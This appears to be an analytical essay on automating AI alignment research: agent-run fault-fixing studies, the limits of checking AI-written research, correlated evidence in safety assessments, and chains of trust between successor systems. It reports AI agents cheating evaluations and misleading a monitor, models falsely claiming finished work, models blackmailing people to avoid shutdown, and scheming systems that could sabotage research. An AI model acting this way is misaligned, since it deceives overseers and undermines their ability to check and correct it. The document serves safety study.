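The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured *c*, the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score that the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean:

score = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₖ)^(1/*k*)

A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.63 but scores only 0.43 by this rule. If a method fails to improve just one of the benchmarks, it scores zero. The rule is close to weakest-link, so an agent could not score well by fixing one symptom and neglecting the others.

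Before training began, an AI monitor read the code for each method and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agents had to describe each method in writing before they saw its result, so they could not make up a rationale afterwards. A separate evaluator prevented the agents from accessing the test examples and rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers also held back one benchmark per fault and never mentioned it to the agents.

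According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the original models in almost all comparisons using Petri, an automated audit that invents new scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged those audits, and it could have the same blind spots as the Claude agents that devised the methods.

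For comparison, the researchers asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test an idea, learn from the score and try again, while the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results.

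The size of the agents' advantage also depends on whether one compares average or best results. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 20 per cent for the human ideas, and that the agents' best method performed 20 per cent better than the best human idea. Only the best idea counts in a best-shot problem, so the smaller difference is the relevant one.

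The agents' figures are also biased upward, because each is the highest score among roughly 150 methods, and the highest of many noisy scores usually belongs to a method that was lucky as well as good. If all 150 methods were equally good and measurement noise had a standard deviation of 3 points (an illustrative figure), the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. The hidden benchmark largely avoids this bias because it wasn't used to choose the top method, so its results are better evidence that the methods work than the agents' winning scores are.

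Some agents tried to exploit this kind of luck. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, the researchers flagged 39 as cheating, some for more than one reason. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its fault, and none became a method that the researchers reported.

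The 39 cases are the ones the researchers caught. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 did much of the checking, reading the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to state its plans to cheat. GPT-6 Astra shows that developers cannot count on later models to do the same.

The check on general abilities also missed that models got worse at following instructions. An appendix to an earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* shows that the winning methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The evaluator passed the methods because each drop was within the margin of error, which was about 11 to 13 points.

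If the methods had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance that all ten would fall is about 1 in 1,000. The true chance is higher because the ten tests used the same prompts and some used the same model, but the most likely explanation is still that the methods lowered the scores. The latest version of the paper claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general abilities. Its new title also limits the claim to well-characterized failures, meaning those researchers already know how to measure.

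### The evaluator becomes the critical part

In these experiments, the search for a method met all three requirements for a best-shot problem. One good method was enough, the evaluator could recognise it, and a bad method wasted only half an hour of training. The agents could therefore produce something useful even if most of their ideas were poor and they occasionally cheated. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

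A large search puts more strain on the evaluator than a small one. The developer in the earlier model accepted the first candidate to pass, so the share of accepted systems that were trustworthy did not depend on how many it was willing to test. Agents chasing a high score are in a different position, because the winner is whichever method scores highest, and a method that exploits a loophole may outscore every honest one. Let *s* be the chance that any one method finds such a loophole, independently of the others. The chance that a loophole wins a search through *n* methods is then

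*P*(a loophole wins) = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

With an illustrative *s* of 0.01, the chance is 0.01 for one method, 0.10 for ten and 0.78 for 150. A benchmark that works for a few human proposals may therefore be useless for an automated search. In the weak-to-strong study, the researchers moved the main search to chat preferences because agents kept finding ways around the maths and coding tasks. The researchers could make this change only because they had noticed the cheating.

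Better evaluators reduce *s*, and tests that the agents never see can expose a false winner afterwards. But both require somebody to know what to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Agents cannot search for a fix to a failure that nobody measures. Other failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each attempt at a fix is slow and expensive, and the agents can make far fewer.

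The agents' attempts were also not fully independent, because most used the same approach. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, a published technique. On power-seeking, 95 per cent used one family of techniques, in which the model learns to prefer one answer over another. If a shared approach is wrong, all the methods that use it fail.

The results of the two studies differ on how much this matters in practice. In the weak-to-strong study, giving each agent a different starting direction helped a lot, even when the direction was vague. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. In the ten-failures study, starting agents from different human ideas did not help, and agents that explored more broadly did not score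 higher.

Chen and colleagues also ran two searches that accepted only ideas an AI judge considered novel. Their scores matched or beat those of the ordinary searches. In the Petri audits, however, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on flattery. The studies' results probably differ because the published literature already contained good approaches to the ten known faults, so agents lost little by converging on them. If a plan relies on AI for problems humans haven't solved, we can't assume that the literature will lead agents to good approaches.

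### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent has to decide what would count as an answer. The study took its research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model has changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

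They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faulty computing environments. They began with sensible hypotheses, close to those the human researchers had started with, but abandoned them after small, weak tests and presented the negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

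Claude Opus 4.8 also powered the agents that beat 28 safety researchers in the ten-failures study. The tasks differed in many ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the same model did very well when it had an evaluator's feedback on which ideas were working, and poorly when it had to judge that for itself. Chen and colleagues measured how well agents search once people have chosen the target, while Kirgis and colleagues also tested the choices made before and after the search.

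Checking had some success in the open-ended setting. The agents could ask for reviews from an AI that saw only the finished paper, and over about fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. But its reviews mixed serious flaws with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. An outside AI reviewer was more lenient, and both agents gave its favourable verdict too much weight.

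Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use AI judgements to train better AI researchers. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish this, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Testing whether AI reviewers recognise good research would require including good papers.

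The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. More recent models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better. The human reviewers had spent months answering the same questions themselves, so they knew what a good answer looked like. Even with better models, nobody will be in that position on the problems developers want an automated alignment researcher to work on.

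### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike's plan relies on people recognising good alignment research more easily than they could produce it. Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, have both argued that people who lack the expertise to do such research also cannot check what they buy. One way to set out the argument is this:

1. People want an AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to solve the problem themselves.
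2. To use its work safely, they have to tell good research from bad.
3. Where no experiment or proof settles the matter, telling good from bad takes much of the same expertise as doing the research.
4. So people are least able to judge the research where they most need it.

An employer who knows nothing about computer security faces this problem when hiring a security expert. A bad expert can sound as confident as a good one, and the company's systems will seem equally secure with either until somebody breaks in. Interviewing more candidates doesn't help much, because the employer still can't recognise the good ones.

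The argument depends on step 3, which is false for some research. Multiplying two prime factors is far easier than finding them, and a reader can often follow a proof she could not have discovered. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But their agents worked on a scored problem in the researchers' own field. The researchers also expect methods to become harder to verify if developers reward agents only for results.

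Experience with human research is less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These results show that experts often disagree about which research is good, even in a field with plenty of experiments. They don't measure how often experts miss errors, because reviewers were judging interest and novelty as well as correctness, and did not have to verify every line.

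Rejecting bad work is also easier than approving good work. A reviewer can reject a paper after finding one serious flaw, as the human experts did with both of the agents' papers. To rely on a paper, she needs to be confident that it has no serious flaws, including ones she would not think to look for.

Carlsmith notes that researchers usually have good reason to believe a colleague is trying to get the right answer and not just to please them. They may have much less evidence of this about an AI, so the same skill at reading papers could be enough to check human research but not automated research. Leike's reply, that people would have the same trouble with proposals from humans, doesn't account for this difference.

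Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to find, even if the AI isn't scheming. An AI may make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't look for them. Their example is a test for scheming saved as "scheming_test.py", a file name that could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Large volumes of research also put reviewers under pressure to read quickly. And aligning a superintelligent system may depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

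They also worry that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 results contain an error, and reviewers can spot only 90 of these errors. If training removes 80 of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, 20 errors remain. The research is much better, but the same ten errors still get past reviewers, who now find ten errors instead of 90 and may decide they can check less carefully.

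Models already present poor work as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour in ordinary use, such as overselling results and playing down problems, mostly on harder or larger tasks. People can catch much of this today, but automated alignment research would consist largely of hard, large tasks, so such behaviour would probably be more common there.

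### Using research to improve the checking

In scalable oversight, people use AI to help them judge work they could not judge alone. For instance, they can break a large question into smaller ones they can answer, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides while a human decides which has the better case. Carlsmith doubts that this always works. He finds it hard to imagine a large team of ordinary online workers correctly judging new research in string theory, however many debates they listen to. But an alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, and he expects work at that level to be much easier to oversee than a superintelligence's.

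His main answer is that researchers can study checking by experiment. They could ask physicists from other specialities to reproduce recent string theory results with the help of an AI that has not seen them. If the physicists regularly get the right results, the method of oversight works on research they could not have judged alone. For conceptual work, where the right answer is often unknown, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI help lets people find more of them.

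Experiments can also test whether an AI trained on checkable problems does well on harder ones. Researchers could train it on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2, where they can still check the answers. Success would be some evidence that it would also do well at difficulty 3, where people can't check its answers. Carlsmith expects people to be able to judge this work much as they judge other normal science, because it is experimental. Automated researchers could then run a great many of these experiments and improve the checks that people need for conceptual research.

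Track records weaken the argument from the ignorant buyer. An employer who knows nothing about security can still learn which ways of choosing an expert have worked for other companies by looking at which of them suffered break-ins. Similarly, developers don't need to understand every piece of alignment research if they can measure how reliably a method of checking separates good research from bad.

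Bowkis and colleagues consider the central difficulty to be that the method has to work on questions nobody can answer yet, although it can be measured only on questions with known answers. A model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests very well, but that helps with designing a better test only if the existing ones really measure honesty. Breaking a question into smaller ones may also leave some hard judgements, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model shows about a naturally trained one. A scheming system could also work honestly on problems whose answers people already know, then cheat on the rest.

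Bowkis and colleagues recommend much the same experiments as Carlsmith, including tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, but they disagree with him about how far success on those tasks would carry over. Researchers can partly answer this by measuring how quickly a method of checking becomes less accurate as problems get harder for the people using it. If accuracy falls slowly, relying on the method slightly beyond the hardest problems people can check is a modest risk. If it falls steeply, or if the research jumps well beyond anything people can check, the earlier results are little evidence that the method still works.

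Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its agents partly for this reason. A method that let a weak supervisor train a strong model well across many fields could help people train AI systems to evaluate fuzzy research. The agents would then have improved the evaluator that later agents need. The methods the agents have found so far do not generalise that well. One made results worse on code, and another had no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

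## Combining research results into a decision to deploy

Even if people could check every study an automated researcher produced, no single study would show whether a developer's next system is safe. Somebody has to combine the findings into one judgement, which Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call an overall safety assessment. It is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely the next system is to be safe to deploy. In their analysis, "safe" means that the system is not scheming. If the next system will do alignment research, the assessment must also include an estimate of whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the system after it.

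An assessment may be a detailed safety case, a risk report or one expert's opinion. To justify deployment, it has to show a low risk and be calibrated. If assessors give many systems a 1 per cent risk of scheming, about one in a hundred of those systems should turn out to be scheming. A low figure that is badly calibrated is worse than no figure, because it gives the developer a reason to deploy.

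In the programme Bowkis and colleagues describe, people at first choose the research targets and write the assessment, while AI agents run experiments and build tests. Later the agents also invent research methods and write more of the assessment, possibly using concepts that people do not know. People then rely on the agents' reports, much as a funding body relies on reports from the teams it pays.

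### A failure that looks like success

Such a programme can fail in three ways, according to Bowkis and colleagues.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What the developer believes |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | The first system is scheming and undermines the research | The research is honest |
| No solution found | People and AI together cannot align the next system | They have not succeeded |
| Undetected systematic errors | The research or the assessment is wrong, though nobody intended it | They have succeeded |

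Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside by assuming that the developer's first system has no hidden aims, then ask what can still go wrong. Their argument is therefore a good test of the best-shot reading.

A developer that finds no solution can keep trying or stop, and its failure is harmless as long as it doesn't deploy anyway. But an undetected error ends the search, because a developer that believes it has succeeded sees no need to try again.

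The error may lie in a single study and go unnoticed because fuzzy research is hard to check. It may also arise when each study is correct within its scope but somebody combines the results wrongly. Checking the papers one at a time cannot reveal the second kind of error, since no single paper contains it.

### Ten favourable papers

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving some evidence that the next system is not scheming. If we treat the papers as independent, the risk looks low. But all ten might assume that the "persona selection model" is correct. According to this theory, a model learns to imitate many characters from human text, and later training mostly selects one of them. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading.

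Bowkis and colleagues attach no numbers to the example, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that before reading the papers, the developer thinks the system is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports results that are three times as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, each one divides the odds of scheming by three:

odds of scheming = 1 / 3¹⁰ = 1 / 59,049

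That is a risk of about 0.002 per cent.

Now suppose that the papers share an assumption with a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming system would produce exactly the same ten results as a harmless one. With a chance of 0.9 the assumption holds, and the results are 59,049 times less likely from a schemer. With a chance of 0.1 it fails, and they are equally likely from either. Compared with a harmless system, a schemer would therefore produce these results with a relative likelihood of

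(0.9 × 1/59,049) + (0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.10

The odds of scheming are now about 0.10 to 1, so the risk is 0.10 / 1.10, or about 9 per cent. That is more than 5,000 times the first figure, although both are based on the same ten papers.

Ten favourable results out of ten are more likely if the papers cannot detect scheming, so they raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10 to about 18 per cent. The risk is 50 per cent if the assumption is false and close to zero if it is true, so the overall risk is about 9 per cent. Averaging the two cases with the original weights of 10 and 90 per cent gives 5 per cent, which is too low because it leaves out what the results show about the assumption.

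For any number of papers *n*, each making the results *k* times as likely from a harmless system, and a chance *q* that their shared assumption is false, the rule is

odds after = odds before × [*q* + (1 − *q*) / *k*ⁿ]

More papers shrink the second term in the brackets and leave the first alone.

| Favourable papers (illustrative) | Risk if independent | Risk if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
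| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

Ninety extra papers that depend on the same assumption lower the risk by about a thousandth of a percentage point. One extra paper of the same strength that does not depend on it lowers the risk from 9.1 to 3.2 per cent. If the original ten papers had been two groups of five, each group relying on a separate assumption with a 10 per cent chance of being false, the risk would have been about 1 per cent.

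Even odds are a pessimistic starting estimate. A developer that initially put the risk of scheming at 10 per cent would end with an estimate of about 1 per cent instead of 9, but more papers of the same kind still could not lower it further.

A 9 per cent risk is alarming, but a developer that knew the figure could decide not to deploy. The danger is that the risk is reported as 0.002 per cent, and the developer may then deploy.

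### Where shared flaws come from

Two papers that use the same interpretability technique obviously depend on each other. Others share flaws because the agents that wrote them have the same training or the people who reviewed them have the same biases. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be linked even if no two of them are. For example, two coin tosses produce three facts: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are unrelated, but together they determine the third.

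Errors can also spread through shared measures. People still design most of the scores that agents try to raise, such as the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong research. Once agents design the scores too, a flaw in one will affect every study that relies on it.

The links between research results can also change suddenly. A sufficiently capable system might learn to manipulate its own training (gradient hacking). Every paper that relied on this being impossible would then become unreliable at once, and anyone who had counted those papers as independent evidence would be far too confident.

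### Are errors in AI research harder to find?

Human researchers also share assumptions, so correlated evidence is not a new problem. But Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in automated research may be harder to find: training rewards work that looks right, AI makes unfamiliar mistakes, its studies are more correlated, it produces more of them, and some arguments may be beyond human understanding. Some of these reasons are much better supported than others.

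The effect of training has the most direct support. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on people's approval. Approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 per cent, depending on the task, while correctness barely improved, and evaluators became more confident in wrong answers. A more accurate training signal largely removed the problem, but developers lack such a signal for tasks that are hard to supervise. Because the study used early models on short questions and programs, it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would be in long research projects.

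A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* argues that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. A field that relies on one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose this protection against correlated mistakes.

Plenty of evidence shows that models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. A model used to grade others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct.

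That isn't yet evidence that AI is worse than people in this respect, since people also fall for the same tempting wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) attempts the comparison, reporting an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions and citing a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. The human range also comes from other research, and the models are several generations old. A more direct comparison, which Kim and colleagues cite, found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

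A test of AI reviewers is closer to checking an assessment. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, so using different systems helped a lot, but no new errors were found by running the same model three times.

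Seven errors still got past all eleven systems that Litvak ranked. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error escaping them all would have been less than 2 per cent. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a reader needed to know. In one paper, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Omissions matter particularly in a safety assessment, where the worst gap may be an experiment that nobody thought to run. Litvak did not count false alarms, checked only some of the results by hand, and used psychology papers rather than alignment research, so the pattern is more informative than the exact scores.

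The volume of automated research is already a problem in some fields. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of coding agents to make progress in several areas of optimisation theory and physical science, without supplying any ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced so much that the researchers estimate a full review would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. This supports the claim that reviewers will fall behind, but not the claim that the unread part is worse.

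The evidence about unfamiliar mistakes is mixed, because people seem to be poor at guessing what AI will get wrong, but in two studies they found the mistakes once they looked. When Kirgis and colleagues recorded what eleven people expected of their research agents, seven thought the agents would select favourable results. The agents instead gave up attractive claims in favour of negative findings. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, none of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat.

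The claim about arguments beyond human understanding rests almost entirely on reasoning about future systems, but mathematics offers a partial precedent. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a 166-page proof that equations describing fluid flow can break down. About ten thousand agents had produced it in 88 hours, and a computer checked it in another 17. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that mathematicians still had to confirm that the computer had checked the statement they cared about. Assessing scheming is harder because nobody knows how to write "this system is not scheming" as a statement a computer could check.

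Other evidence suggests that better records would expose many errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a study by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in AI-written research. The dataset was split evenly between sound and flawed work. Auditors who saw only the paper were right 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while those who also had records of how the AI had done the research were right 81.5 per cent of the time. Kirgis and colleagues similarly found five cases in which an agent's assistants invented or misreported results, all of which the supervising agent caught. But these are mistakes that a record can reveal, whereas a record of ten careful studies would not show that the theory behind all of them was false.

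### Learning from failure

In science, later results usually expose an error that researchers share, though Bowkis and colleagues note that this works better in physics, where people can easily test ideas, than in psychology. In alignment, the result that exposes the error might be a deployed system that turns against its developers.

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes the difficulty as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly, but if it fails the patient may die. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to patients. Developers who want an AI to make money can move from safe tests to direct ones in small steps. They can have it trade with imaginary money, then with real money, and then try to raise the value of a company. They learn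 more from each step and lose more if it goes wrong, but the losses remain bearable. For alignment, the most direct test would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and watch what happens, which nobody could safely do even once. Griffin thinks much depends on whether researchers can find tests between the safe and direct extremes.

Learning can also break down long before that point, because training on human approval leaves the errors that people miss. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* compares this to a software company that rewards its staff for reducing error messages. Some faults get fixed, while others just stop producing messages. A serious failure might then come without smaller ones first, and according to the essay this can happen even with weak systems.

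Leike and others think that gradual deployment does let people learn from failure. Leike's own experience is an example. According to *Alignment is not solved*, he was worried enough in 2025 by signs of misbehaviour in heavily trained models to write an internal memo. For instance, many models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training data aimed at such behaviour, the measured rate fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, and Leike now says the memo aged badly.

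Several researchers quoted by Transformer have a similar view. Adrià Garriga-Alonso expects current strategies to be enough, partly because developers can fail many times and recover, and he left his AI safety job for that reason. Hubinger values deliberately misaligned models because researchers can test a remedy on them, see it fail and try again without endangering anyone. Supporters can also point out that people will keep reviewing the most important results for some time. If these reviewers notice the same error in many studies, they can tell the agents to avoid it.

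Recent events give this view some support. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that investigators counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The failure was serious, but people noticed it and could investigate it afterwards. Developers can learn a lot from such incidents.

The disagreement is mostly about failures that give no such warning. Gradual deployment helps to the extent that misaligned systems make early mistakes. Suppose the developer with ten papers and a 9 per cent risk first deploys the system to a small group of users for a year. If a scheming system had a 90 per cent chance of revealing itself during that year, an uneventful year cuts the risk to about 1 per cent. If a scheming system would have waited for a better opportunity, the uneventful year is no evidence, and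 the risk is still 9 per cent.

It also matters how gradual the change really is. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as expecting problems to be especially likely when systems become more powerful than humans, because the range of things they could do, including deceiving people, then expands radically. Greenblatt tells Transformer that a lot breaks down once models are far above human level. Even if ability grows in small steps, the harm a failure does, or how easily people can see it, could change a lot. Leike concedes part of this when he calls present alignment work "easy mode".

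Leike's evidence therefore justifies confidence that people can fix faults they can observe and measure, but it gives much less support to a safety assessment whose central assumption nobody can test before deployment.

### Ways to make the assessment sounder

Bowkis and colleagues do not regard the problem as hopeless. One response is to train agents on easier tasks of the same kind and hope the skill carries over. To teach an agent to combine correlated evidence, developers could have it predict groups of related events with known outcomes, such as election results in neighbouring regions. They could then measure whether it gave ten related clues less weight than ten independent ones. But alignment researchers may not know what their papers have in common, whereas pollsters know a good deal about why neighbouring regions vote alike. Developers would need either a good theory of how skills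 carry over or some other way to check the agent's assessments, and they would be training on easier tasks because they lack such a check.

Scalable oversight could provide part of that check by breaking the assessment into smaller questions. For example, when two AI systems debate a claim, they break it into logical steps, and a human judge has to examine only the step in dispute. If every step is valid, so is the conclusion. Probabilities don't combine this way. In the ten-paper example, a judge could correctly decide that each paper makes scheming three times less likely and still approve a final figure that is wrong by a factor of 5,000. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine correlated judgements.

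Safety engineers have proposed a more explicit approach, the Bayesian belief network, which is a diagram of claims with probabilities attached and arrows showing which claims depend on which. Adding the shared assumption to the diagram, with an arrow to each of the ten papers, would give the right answer of 9 per cent. But the analyst has to know about the assumption and choose a probability for it. A cautious analyst can also add the claim that something unknown is wrong with the whole approach. Nobody can measure the probability of that claim, but a developer that writes one down has to defend it. A developer that starts from even odds and reports a risk of 0.1 per cent implies that the chance of an unknown shared flaw is no higher than about 0.1 per cent.

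In the remaining proposal, an agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that capture what the field had learned. Bowkis and colleagues call this compactification. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the studies would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. People could then check a handful of results instead of thousands. This seems better than asking an agent to pick the most important papers, because that would rely on the agent's judgement of what is important.

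But the score measures how faithfully the short version represents the research, so if the research rests on a false theory, a faithful summary will too. Condensing the research may still help people notice the theory, because an assumption is easier to spot in five papers than in 5,000.

Repeating studies, as Leike suggests, would expose lucky results and simple mistakes, but this also has a limit. Replications that use the same reasoning as the original study will reproduce any flaw in that reasoning, much as Litvak's repeated runs of one model found no new errors. A replication is much more useful if it uses a different method and, where possible, a different developer's model.

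Researchers can at least measure how well any of these arrangements works. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would estimate how often errors get past an assessment, just as planting saboteurs estimates how often they get past tests of the first system. Litvak's benchmark is a small version of this exercise. The most useful error to plant here would be a false assumption shared by every paper.

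### Counting lines of evidence

The number of papers is a poor guide to how many separate chances a developer has of catching a scheming system. Ten papers that share an assumption amount to roughly one chance, because they all fail if it is false, whereas three lines of evidence with independent assumptions amount to three. If each of those three assumptions has a 10 per cent chance of being false and each line is otherwise strong, a scheming system escapes all three only if all three assumptions are false, which has a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

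This part of the plan can have a best-shot structure, because one sound line of evidence is enough to expose a bad system. But the developer has to act on that evidence even when other lines disagree. If a system is bad, and two lines look reassuring while one looks alarming, a developer that goes with the majority disregards the only line that detected the problem.

Automated research tends to produce more papers within an existing line of evidence, and Anthropic's agents mostly settled on one or two approaches per fault even when they were free to try others. To add a new line, somebody has to think of a different way the existing research could be wrong. The new line also has to actually differ from the others. If there is a 1 per cent chance that all three lines share some deeper flaw, perhaps because copies of one model designed them all, the risk in the example rises from 0.1 per cent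 back to about 1 per cent, and further research by the same copies may not reduce it.

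## Passing trust from one system to the next

A sound safety assessment covers only the next system, but bootstrapping usually takes several successive systems before one is capable enough to align a superintelligence. People have to assess the safety of every system in this chain correctly.

Each successor has to keep the intentions its developers meant to give it, be good enough at research for the harder problem it will face, and report accurately what it found and how sure it is. Failing at any one of these can break the chain of trust. A well-meaning system with poor research judgement will train its successor badly. A capable, well-meaning system that oversells its results, as current models often do, will mislead both people and its successor about which methods work.

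### How reliability multiplies

Let *e*ᵢ be the chance that step *i* fails, given that all the earlier steps went well. The chance that *n* steps all go well is

*P*(all go well) = (1 − *e*₁) × (1 − *e*₂) × … × (1 − *e*ₙ)

The table gives the result for five illustrative chains.

| Chance that a step fails (illustrative) | One step | Five steps | Ten steps | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 per cent | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0 |
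| Always 1 per cent | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Starts at 5 per cent and halves each time | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Starts at 5 per cent and falls by a tenth each time | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Starts at 1 per cent and doubles each time | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

If each step is 95 per cent reliable, ten steps have a 0.60 chance of all going well, and 99 per cent reliability raises this to 0.90. At any constant error rate, a long enough chain will almost certainly fail.

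If the chance of error starts at 5 per cent and halves at each step, the chance of success stays above 0.90 however long the chain is. The chance of any failure can't exceed the sum of the errors, and 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … never exceeds 10 per cent. If the errors shrink more slowly, each only a tenth smaller than the one before, an endless chain has a 0.60 chance of success, about the same as ten steps at a constant 5 per cent.

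A chain whose error starts at 1 per cent and doubles at each step has a better chance of success than the halving chain for the first three steps, but a worse one from the fourth. Its chance of success is 0.72 after five steps and 0.18 after seven, and the eighth step is certain to fail. A chain's chance of success therefore depends much more on whether errors shrink or grow than on how reliable the first step is.

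By the same arithmetic, bootstrapping in small steps helps a lot only if the risk of a jump shrinks faster than its size. Suppose a single jump from human-level research to superintelligence has a 40 per cent risk of failure. If risk is proportional to the size of the jump, ten jumps of a tenth the size carry a 4 per cent risk each, and the chance of success rises only from 0.60 to 0.66. If risk is proportional to the square of the size, each small jump carries a 0.4 per cent risk, and the chance rises to 0.96. But if every new system carries a 5 per cent risk however small the jump, the chance after ten jumps is 0.60, the same as for the single jump.

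### Why a system might help to correct its own flaws

The best-known argument that errors shrink comes from Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*. He calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. This includes making sure that later systems do the same. His argument runs roughly as follows:

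1. An AI system generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences.
2. If it has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, its successors will therefore tend to inherit the distortion, and may add to it.
3. A corrigible system prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences, even if it doesn't yet know exactly what they are.
4. It does know that the overseer would want its picture of those preferences to get better.
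5. So it will help to correct its own distortions, and its successors will be closer to what the overseer wants.

Christiano compares the usual fear about AI building AI to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall. He pictures corrigible systems as walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to one side leads back to the middle. Developers then only have to get the first system's values close enough to right that it wants to be corrected. Greenblatt's "Basin of Good Deference" is a more demanding version of this idea, since he also wants the system to be wise and competent.

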